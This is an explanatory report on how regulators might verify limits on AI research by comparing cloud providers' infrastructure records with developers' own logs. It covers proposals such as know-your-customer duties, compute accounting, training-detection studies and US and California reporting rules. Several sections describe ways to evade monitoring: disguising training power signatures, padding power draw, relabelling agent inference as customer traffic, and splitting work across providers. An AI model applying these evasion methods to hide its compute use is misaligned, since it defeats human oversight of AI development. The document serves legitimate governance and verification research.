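# What split control between cloud providers and AI developers offers verifiers

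## Who controls what in a rented AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of computers, wired together to share one job, that a company uses to train AI models or run them for users. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips made for AI work, such as GPUs (graphics processing units). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most advanced models need data centers with tens of thousands of these chips, and that AI companies often rent because the upfront cost is so large. The developer, the company that builds the models, is then the tenant of a cloud provider, which runs computing hardware and rents it out. OpenAI has had such an arrangement with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

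Renting splits control of the cluster between two companies. The provider runs the hardware, and its systems log which machines it handed over, for how many hours, how much power they drew and when parts failed. These logs form the infrastructure record. The developer decides what the machines do, and its systems log job names, code versions and experiment results, which form the developer record. Both companies keep these logs for ordinary business reasons. A regulator, auditor or treaty body checking whether a developer keeps to a limit on AI research (a verifier) might compare the two records, much as a tax inspector compares a shop's books with its bank statements. Whether the comparison could work depends first on which parts of the cluster each company controls.

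### The stack from the ground up

Engineers describe a cluster as a stack in which each layer of equipment or software relies on the layers below it. The bottom layer is the building, with its electrical supply and cooling. The provider owns the building or leases it from a landlord, so someone other than the AI developer renting the cluster reads the electricity meter. The meter shows the site's total power draw and how it changes over the day. An analyst can infer from this whether the machines are busy, and perhaps guess at the kind of work.

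The servers in the building often have eight accelerators each, and switches and cables connect them into one network. The provider buys and installs this equipment and replaces what breaks, so it holds the inventory of serial numbers and knows which customer had which machines on which dates. It can also measure how much data passes through its switches.

Each server has a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that stays on when the server is off. An operator can use it to restart the machine, read its temperature and power sensors, and replace its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware). Providers generally don't give tenants access to the controllers, because a tenant with access could leave altered firmware behind for the next tenant. A controller's sensors can detect heat and faults but not what a program is for.

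Whether the provider controls the hypervisor depends on the kind of rental. A hypervisor is software below the tenant's operating system that divides a server into virtual machines and isolates them from each other. In a virtual-machine rental, the provider runs the hypervisor and can in principle use it to read the virtual machines' memory, unless the provider has designed that access out or the hardware encrypts the memory (a set of features known as confidential computing). The hypervisor usually gives the tenant direct access to whole accelerators, so the provider does not see their individual operations. In a bare-metal rental, the provider runs no hypervisor. The tenant gets the entire server and installs all the software, so the provider has to observe it from outside, through the network, the power supply and the management controller.

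In both kinds of rental, the tenant normally controls the operating system and everything above it. This includes the driver, the program that operates the accelerators and measures how busy each one is. A provider may offer monitoring software that collects those measurements, but the tenant administers the system it runs on and can usually switch the software off or change what it sends.

Orchestration is the software that decides which jobs run on which machines. Its queue lists who submitted each job, the job's name, the code it runs, and how many accelerators it gets. Some providers sell orchestration as a managed service and keep the queue on their own systems, though the tenant still chooses the job names.

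The top layer consists of research agents, AI systems that write code, start experiments and read the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, reports that agents can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. One instruction from a person may therefore start a long chain of jobs, which the orchestration software handles much as it handles jobs from a human engineer. Only the developer's systems log which model ordered a job, on whose instruction and after what human review.

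| Layer | Virtual-machine rental | Bare-metal rental | Developer-owned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Developer or its landlord |
| Servers and network | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Management controllers | Provider | Provider, as a rule | Developer |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None, unless the tenant adds one | Developer, if there is one |
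| Operating system | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |
| Orchestration | Tenant, except in managed services | Tenant, except in managed services | Developer |
| Research agents | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |

A contract can change any of these usual arrangements, but in either kind of rental the tenant controls almost everything related to the purpose of the work.

### Rules that a verifier might have to check

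On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The commentator Zvi, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

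The letter did not specify what would be limited. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined it in August 2026, when it had over 1,300 signatures, and called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. The institute also pointed out that US federal and state law require minimal public disclosure of how a company divides its computing between training, other research and paying customers. The technology for checking such things from outside is immature, and by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on it. A verifier would therefore have to start with what the developer reports. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that self-reports by AI companies may not always be reliable, because the incentives to obscure the results were growing.

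More specific proposals followed the letter. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested that a developer might have to spend at least 70% of its computing on inference (running finished models) for outside customers, and another 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes. Alternatively, they proposed letting developers use a model for AI research only when some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included a speed limit among the principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the version that Lifland quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

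These rules differ greatly in which parts of the stack a verifier would need to see. To check a waiting period, a verifier needs to know when a model finished training and everything it did inside the company afterwards. A provider might notice a block of machines going idle at the end of a long training run, which would give a rough date. But the provider has no log of which model an agent used the following week, because that information is at the top of the stack.

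The 70/25 rule concerns quantities, so a provider's records are better suited to checking it, though only partly. A developer with 100,000 rented accelerators running around the clock uses 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. Of these, 1.68 million would have to go to outside customers and 600,000 to published safety work, leaving 120,000 for everything else. The provider can confirm the 2.4 million because it bills for them. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably also learn to distinguish large-scale training from inference, using data they mostly have already. But a research agent planning its next experiment is also doing inference, the same kind of computation as answering a paying customer, so a developer could record its in-house agents as customer traffic and this classification would not reveal it. Data leaving the site might, since customers' answers go out and much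 of the agents' output stays in, but the tenant has considerable control over its own traffic. Lifland and colleagues did not expect even an auditor to distinguish safety research from other research reliably, so they would make the developer publish the work instead.

Both sets of proposals therefore put people inside the company. Lifland and colleagues would rely on outside auditors with extensive internal access. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and described them as the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable. Such people can read code and question staff, which no cloud provider can do. But for most of what agents do in a day, they too depend on logs written by the developer's own systems, and reading those logs won't reveal a job that was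 never recorded in them.

### Declared and undeclared work

That gap corresponds to a distinction that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* between checking declared uses of computing, which a party has itself reported, and searching for undeclared ones. For declared work, a verifier has to establish that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared work, it has to establish that the developer has accounted for all the use of its known data centers, and then that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

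A provider's logs are much more useful for some of these tasks than for others. If a developer declares a job as a safety evaluation, the provider can confirm that some machines were busy at the time. But Heim and colleagues judged that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot currently confirm whether a particular evaluation took place or what data went into a training run. They hoped confidential computing might one day let customers prove such things without revealing confidential information.

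The infrastructure record is strongest at revealing undeclared work on known machines. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisory board, argues that computing power is useful to verifiers partly because it can be measured and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The verifier subtracts the total hours of all declared jobs from the hours the provider supplied. In the example above, if the declared jobs came to 2 million accelerator-hours on a day when the provider supplied 2.4 million and the machines ran at high load throughout, the developer would have to explain the remaining 400,000 hours.

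Part of any such difference is innocent, because machines fail, jobs crash and restart, and accelerators wait for data. A verifier has to allow for this, but a developer could hide computation within the allowance. If the verifier tolerated a 5% discrepancy (an illustrative figure), a developer could hide 120,000 accelerator-hours a day, equivalent to 5,000 accelerators running continuously. Baker and colleagues aim to cover uses of thousands of chips over several months, so they would want a verifier to catch a hidden program of that size. How well subtraction works therefore depends on how accurately the two companies keep their ordinary records.

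This method also works only for the machines on the provider's list. If a developer rents from two providers and owns a third cluster, only its own records cover all the machines it uses, and a verifier would need all three sets of totals. The method cannot find machines that no one has reported. The Institute for Progress proposes that intelligence agencies look for those using satellite images, chip supply tracing and other methods.

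### When a second record is worth having

Heim and colleagues argued for using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with record keeping as one of four roles. Record keeping is attractive because most of the logs already exist. Baker and colleagues, who had in mind states determined to conceal violations, listed six "largely independent" ways of checking: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors for things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A provider's ordinary business logs are not among the six. But the chip features, taps and sensors will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, so for now the logs have the advantage of being available.

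Both approaches rely on combining separate pieces of evidence, which helps only if the pieces are independent. Suppose a verifier finds that the provider's log and the developer's log agree. How much this should reassure the verifier depends on the probability of agreement if the developer is honest, divided by the probability of agreement if it is cheating. If the provider takes its own measurements, the logs might agree nine times in ten with an honest developer, since logs are messy, and three times in ten with a dishonest one. The ratio is then 3, so a verifier who began at even odds should now think honesty three times as likely as cheating. If the provider instead fills in its log from labels the developer typed, the logs might agree nine times in ten whether or not the developer cheats. The ratio is then 1, and the verifier learns nothing from having two logs. Records are independent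 when different parties make them and neither party can change or dictate the other's.

A verifier should check whether each record a provider offers was made without the developer's help, whether it is relevant to the verifier's question, and whether its keeper would report truthfully.

Electricity meters, switch counters and inventories of serial numbers are independent of the tenant, but job labels are not, and neither is monitoring software that the tenant can edit. Some evidence falls in between because the provider accurately measures something the tenant has staged. For instance, a developer could run pointless arithmetic to keep its power draw flat, and the meter would still be accurate. Heim and colleagues listed resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems of classifying workloads from outside.

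Records from higher up the stack, however, tend to be more relevant. A meter reading is almost no help in checking whether a company observed a 60-day wait, while an agent's own log of its experiments is direct evidence but comes entirely from the developer. If any records are useful, they will be those from the middle of the stack, such as network traffic or the hours given to each group of machines, and how useful they are will depend on the rule.

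Whether a provider reports truthfully depends more on its interests than on its equipment, and it earns its money from the tenant it would be reporting on. Billing offers some protection, because the provider wants to charge for every hour and the tenant has reason to dispute any hour it did not get. The total hours should therefore be fairly accurate even when the two companies are close. Billing gives no such protection to records of what kind of work the machines were doing, because invoices don't depend on them.

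## The 2024 proposal to use cloud providers as intermediaries

US law requires banks to identify their customers, including the ultimate owners of a company that opens an account, and to watch for suspicious activity and report it to the Treasury. These "know-your-customer" duties apply even though banks, like cloud providers, earn their money from the customers they might have to report. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI computing on a large scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (March 2024), by the same two researchers and six co-authors, built a broader proposal on that idea.

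### The banking model

Egan and Heim's proposal responded to a gap in US export controls. The rules restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent those chips over the internet, and US providers had no duty to verify who was renting them. Egan and Heim preferred supervising these rentals to banning them, because a provider can cut off a tenant at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

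The proposed checks would apply only to customers using about as much computing as it took to train the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4. The provider would collect incorporation papers, the names of directors and owners, and a general statement of what the computing was for. It would monitor whether usage fit that statement and report customers who matched risk profiles set by the government. Because few customers would qualify, the authors expected the burden to be far lighter than in banking, where US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

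The history of the banking rules gives less reason to expect voluntary honesty. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or banks, a practice called structuring.

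The comparison with banks also overstates how much a cloud provider knows. A bank knows the amount and recipient of a payment because it carries out the payment itself, whereas a cloud provider supplies machines on which the customer carries out the regulated activity. The provider's records therefore tend to show who the customer is, how much hardware they rent and how much electricity it uses, rather than what they run on it.

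### Four roles

Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles and judged how feasible each was with the technology of early 2024. The first role was security, which meant guarding buildings, hardware and networks to prevent theft of the models. They thought good ordinary practice would stop opportunistic attackers but not a well-resourced state.

The second role was record keeping, which the authors rated highly feasible because providers already hold most of the logs.

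Verifying goes further, because the provider itself checks what a customer has said. The authors gave the example of a rule that developers must notify the government before training a model above a certain size. A developer might tell its provider that it is training several small models, which the rule does not cover. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits several small jobs or one large one, and flag a mismatch for investigation. The authors judged checks on identity, type of work and amount of computing to be feasible or likely feasible, but not checks on the code or data.

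The last role is enforcement. Providers routinely close accounts or reduce the number of machines a customer can use. In 2024, however, they could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore enforce a cap on a developer's total computing, but not a rule that a new model must stay out of AI research for 60 days.

In the example of the small models, the provider compares the developer's declaration with its own infrastructure record, as a verifier would want to do. But the verifier would see only the outcome. To protect confidentiality, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers might report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A regulator that received no report would then have to decide whether the provider had found nothing, had not looked or had chosen not to tell. Heim and colleagues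 wanted spot checks on providers for reasons like this, and warned that a provider with close financial ties to its tenant has an unusually strong incentive to collude. They proposed the same duties for companies that run their own data centers, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its computing internal.

Most of this remains a proposal. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share information about them with the US government. It thought that providers probably know something about their largest customers, but that this informal awareness is no substitute for a system of verification and reporting.

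### What a provider already knows

To find out what data the providers hold, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data into five kinds.

| Data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could the customer falsify or distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
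| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster level | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs, usually at a cost in speed |
| Server level | How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Some providers | Partly, in the same way |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No | Not applicable, since the provider cannot normally inspect it |

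Billing data is the hardest for a tenant to falsify because the provider creates it when assigning the machines. A tenant can lie about why it wants 10,000 accelerators, but it cannot use more than the provider's allocation system lists.

Customer identity is weaker evidence, though this matters less for famous customers. A regulator checking OpenAI does not need Oracle to establish who OpenAI is. Identity matters if a developer rents additional machines through a subsidiary or front company, because those machines would be missing from the regulator's total for that developer. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to trace an account's ultimate owners as well as the company named on it.

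How easily providers can collect the measurements in the server-level row depends heavily on the kind of rental. Heim and colleagues noted that they are difficult to collect on bare metal. Code and data are deliberately closed to providers, whose contracts generally promise that staff will not look at customer data unless the law or the running of the service requires it.

Later work supports the 2024 judgement on billing data. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and put cloud billing records and related data in the most mature category, "currently deployable". According to Ansari, their main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own machines.

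### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues used the term compute accounting for estimating how many operations a customer's machines performed. An operation is a single calculation, usually one multiplication or addition. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It is always well below 100% in large training runs because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

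The US reporting threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations for one training run. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of that period, for 90 days at 34% utilisation. They did not give the speed they assumed for each chip. Nvidia's figure for the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. The calculation is then:

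60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

This is well over the threshold. At that speed, about 38,000 chips would be enough, or the 60,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in 57 days. The paper's estimate holds only if each chip has a peak speed of around 630 trillion operations a second. A regulator who used the lower speed would expect the developer to reach the threshold a month later than it did, even though the provider's bill was correct to the hour.

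The provider's records give two of the four numbers in the estimate, the number of chips and how long they ran. The manufacturer supplies the peak speed, but this depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100, for example, runs about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Utilisation depends on the tenant's software. Heim and colleagues called the estimate "theoretical" when the provider assumes a value for utilisation and "empirical" when the provider measures what the hardware did.

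The theoretical method is most useful for ruling out that a developer crossed the threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, 13,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic would need 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that rented fewer and had no other machines could not have crossed the threshold in that time. With 38,000 or more, it could have done so at ordinary utilisation. Between those numbers, the answer depends on utilisation, which the provider has to measure or ask the developer about.

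Measuring how many operations a tenant runs is harder. Accelerators contain counters that track the instructions they execute, but reading them usually takes privileged software on the server, and in a bare-metal rental the tenant controls that software. Without that access, a provider can use power draw and the traffic between servers, but neither converts neatly into a count of operations. A chip's power use, for example, does not rise in proportion to its output. Ansari found that chips with tamper-resistant meters for counting operations still needed research and development in 2026. Providers therefore still have to estimate the largest tenants' operations by multiplying the usage they bill for by an informed guess about how intensively the chips ran.

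Egan and Heim proposed keeping a running total of each customer's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), with warnings when the customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. On the figures above, 10²⁶ operations take about 83 million H100-hours, so the warnings would come at about 41 million and 66 million. A customer with 60,000 chips would reach those levels after 29 and 46 days.

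The 2024 proposal also cautions that a customer's total computing use overstates the size of any one training run. The total includes trial runs and revisions, and can be two to four times what the final run uses. This complicates enforcement of a threshold for single training runs, but it is closer to an advantage for a limit on AI research, which is supposed to cover trial runs too.

### Telling training from other work

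Compute accounting measures how much compute was used, but not what it was used for. Workload classification uses outside signals to infer whether machines are training a model, serving one to users or doing something else. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to stand out because it would occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, its servers would exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic would pass between the cluster and the internet. They suggested that providers ask customers to declare what they were running, check the declarations with automatic classifiers, and follow up doubtful cases by hand.

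The proposal's best evidence came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of server measurements from over 3,000 jobs that used AI accelerators. Classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. The proposal gave several reasons why such results might not carry over to a commercial cloud. In most such studies, the researchers had run the jobs themselves, so the software and data were unusually uniform, and the studies covered few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer who wanted to hide a training run would also try to change its outward signs, though the proposal suggested that the lost efficiency might make this too expensive at the scale of a leading model.

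In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate disguise, and that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Three studies in the next six months provided much of the missing evidence.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips produce as standard, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. Over five further rounds, they invented ways to disguise training workloads and retrained the classifier to detect them. It averaged about 95% accuracy on types of disguise it had not met before, but fell to 43% on the hardest, in which the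 evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to hide than jobs on one. The largest machine in the study had eight accelerators, so the results provide little direct evidence about clusters of tens of thousands.

This study is difficult to apply to large rentals because Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. A developer renting bare metal also controls the operating system and the driver. This makes it closer to the other kind of evader they consider, a company that operates its own hardware and could return forged readings. They accept that their results hold against such a company only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

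An instrument outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of measurements, on models their classifier had not seen. They also tested four ways of disguising training. A classifier prepared for evasion still recognised training at least 99% of the time against three of them. It recognised training 48% to 88% of the time against the fourth, and at least 98% after they added a rule designed for that case. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which supports the 2024 argument that hiding is expensive.

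Monitoring a building's electricity supply would be more practical than fitting a probe to every accelerator. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm that appears when thousands of chips repeat the same training step together. On simulated data, with a meter taking at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs that an operator had declared as inference, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations in its strongest form, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also made the operator use 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. Nobody has yet shown that the method performs this well on a real site, with several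 tenants and ordinary equipment faults.

These results strengthen both the 2024 judgement that providers can recognise large-scale training and the case for split control. If electricity use can reveal training about as well as software readings can, the provider has evidence of what kind of work a tenant is running, and that evidence does not pass through the tenant's systems.

The categories still fit limits on AI research poorly. Heim and colleagues divided a model's life into design, training, enhancement (further training of a finished model) and deployment. Experiments with new architectures and algorithms belong to design, but they proposed focusing on the largest jobs and ignoring the vast majority of others. An automated research program might consist mainly of jobs below that size. The 2026 studies distinguish training from inference and non-AI work, so an experiment by a research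 agent would look like any other small training run.

Error rates also matter more for checking quotas than for finding one enormous training run. The proposed 70/25 rule leaves 5% of a developer's computing for work outside its two quotas, so a classifier that misclassified 5% of the machine-hours could miss or falsely report an amount as large as the whole remainder.

### Splitting work among providers

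Structuring, or splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, has an equivalent in computing. If a rule applies above a certain number of operations, a developer can divide the work among several providers so that none of them records enough to trigger it. The developer can move a partly trained model from one provider to the next, or have several clusters train copies of the model in parallel and exchange updates. When money moves between two banks, both record the payment, but the bills for machine-hours bought from two cloud companies are connected only by the customer's name.

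To detect work split among providers in sequence, Heim and colleagues recommended that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer must average about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If it spends 30 days with each of three providers, each provider sees only a third of the total, but it also sees machines running at the full rate and can ask what they were for. This check fails if the developer divides the work equally among all three providers at once, because each then sees only a third of the rate as well.

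Their main reply was that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to train the next generation while staying below it at each one, and few companies can supply large enough clusters. The argument is weaker for a model only slightly over the threshold, since one that needs three times that amount would take just four providers.

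The 2024 proposal also called for providers to exchange information. Egan and Heim had already warned that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other about their customers. They pointed to a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had stated that well-designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. A companion paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, recommended monitoring use below the threshold as well, partly to detect structuring (splitting up use to stay under the threshold).

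Fist, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, later examined the problem in more detail in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). Seferis and Fist concluded that providers could probably detect split workloads. The conclusion depended on three assumptions: that fewer than ten providers could host the training of a leading model, that each checked its customers' identities, and that providers reported large jobs to each other or to a central body. They acknowledged that such reporting existed only in part and said the main obstacle was political.

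Technical advances have since made it easier for an evader to split training across providers. Conventional training needs very fast connections between chips, which strongly favours keeping them in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that exchange updates much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. The same paper concludes that parallel splitting has become significantly more feasible and will be difficult to detect unless providers share information. Seferis and Fist noted that the experiments they knew of had used only four sites with eight accelerators each, and that nobody knew whether the methods would work at the largest scale. By May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence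 Research Institute, considered that recent advances could let developers train leading models on scattered hardware. The scarcity of large providers is still an obstacle to splitting, but the need to keep chips together is a weaker one than it was in 2024.

AI research is easier to split between cloud providers than a training run, because separate experiments do not have to exchange updates. A developer can place a thousand of them with different providers and lose almost nothing. It may do so without intending to hide anything, since companies like Anthropic already rent from both Amazon and Google. A regulator can add up the machine-hours on the accounts it knows about, but to find the others, every large provider must apply the ownership checks that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. Ansari rated such checks technically straightforward for a single company and said the difficulty lies in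 coordination between companies.

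## Laws that asked cloud operators to report on AI customers

If each provider reported to the government, providers would not need to exchange customer information with each other. Between October 2023 and September 2024, US officials and California's legislature wrote four measures that would have required some reporting of this kind, but none is in force. A verifier comparing two companies' records would have needed both companies to describe the same training run, and the four measures differ in how close they came to requiring this.

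### The three duties in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers, cluster owners and cloud providers (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers had to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe current and planned training, name the holders of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), explain their security measures and submit the results of safety tests.

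Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

Cloud providers had to report only when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote a fuller definition, a model counted if its training run took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. The provider had to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Biden based this duty on emergency powers against foreign threats, which helps explain why it left out American customers. He based the other two duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information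 from industry.

If an American developer had rented a large cluster from an American provider, the government would have received the developer's report on its training run and the provider's report on the cluster. The provider's report did not have to name the tenant or give the rental dates, but officials could have used it to calculate the most computation the cluster could perform in a given time. A cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second needs 11.6 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about 34 days at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed. Officials could therefore have checked whether a declared run was possible on a given cluster, but they could not have detected an undeclared run, because another customer might have been using the cluster at the time.

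The thresholds for developers and clusters were also poorly matched. At Nvidia's figure for 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. The 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' example could therefore pass the developer's threshold within 90 days without their owner having to report the cluster. At the chips' 8-bit speed, which is roughly twice as high, the same cluster would exceed the cluster threshold. The order did not specify which speed to use, and it did not instruct anyone to compare the reports.

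### Two Commerce proposals and the gap between them

Commerce assigned its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, to turn the order into regulations. The bureau's first proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 29, 2024), covered cloud providers. Part of it carried out a January 2021 order against hackers who rent American servers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who controlled such a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would also have had to collect basic details from American customers, but not verify them. The proposal expressly covered bare-metal rentals.

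Its AI section was much more specific than the executive order. Within 15 days of a foreign customer's transaction that could lead to a large training run, or of learning about one, the provider would have had to report:

- the customer's name, owners, address, payment details and internet addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and end dates
- the type of accelerator
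- the security measures protecting the model's weights, and any relevant breaches in the past four years

The provider had to certify that all this was true and complete, and faced civil or criminal penalties for a false report.

A verifier could do far more with such a report than with the address of a cluster, because the report describes the run itself. But the expected dates and estimated operations are forecasts, and usually only the customer knows how it protects its weights. The proposal did not require the provider to attach bills or power measurements, so a provider could have filled in the form by asking its customer. The government would then have received the developer's own account through the provider.

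The provider's duty applied only if it had "knowledge" of the run. The bureau defined knowledge to include awareness that a run was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not ignore obvious signs. But the AI section did not require it to monitor what its machines were doing.

Two of the bureau's worked examples bear on who else might have served as a witness. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, partly through credits for its own cloud, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a large model. The investor has to report despite its financial stake in the customer. In the other, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report, but the building's owner does not, even though it could read the electricity meter and had less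 reason to protect the client.

The bureau's second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, covered developers and cluster owners. Any American company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months, or planning to acquire a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, would have had to notify the bureau each quarter. The bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The proposal raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

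The bureau had to ask about training plans, weights, safety tests and other risks, which are all questions for a developer. A cloud provider that built no models of its own would have had little to answer, although the bureau was free to ask more.

Together, the two proposals would have produced one description of most large training runs. An American developer would have described its own run, while its cloud provider reported only that the cluster existed. For a foreign developer working from abroad, the provider would have described the run and the developer would not have had to report anything. The exception was probably the American subsidiary of a foreign company. It would have had to report its own training runs because it was organised under US law, and its cloud provider would have had to report the same run if the subsidiary was acting for its foreign parent. The bureau would then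 have held two descriptions of one run, both with dates and a size if the bureau had asked the subsidiary for those details. Neither proposal included a step for matching the two descriptions.

An official who doubted a developer's report could still have asked for the cloud provider's bills, because the Defense Production Act lets the government demand business records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. But someone would first have had to suspect a problem.

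Commerce did collect one round of information, through a mandatory survey sent on January 26, 2024 to developers it had identified as working on, or planning, the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Neither proposal had become final by then. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order on foreign customers, which Trump himself had issued. Even so, CNAS noted that providers still had no binding duty in June 2026.

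### California's duties on cluster operators

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), treated foreign and American customers alike. It applied to operators of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027, a covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, or an expensive modification of one.

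The operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it gave, and then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The operator had to repeat this assessment each time the customer came back for the same amount of computing. It also had to log the internet addresses the customer used to administer the machines, with dates and times. It had to keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run models.

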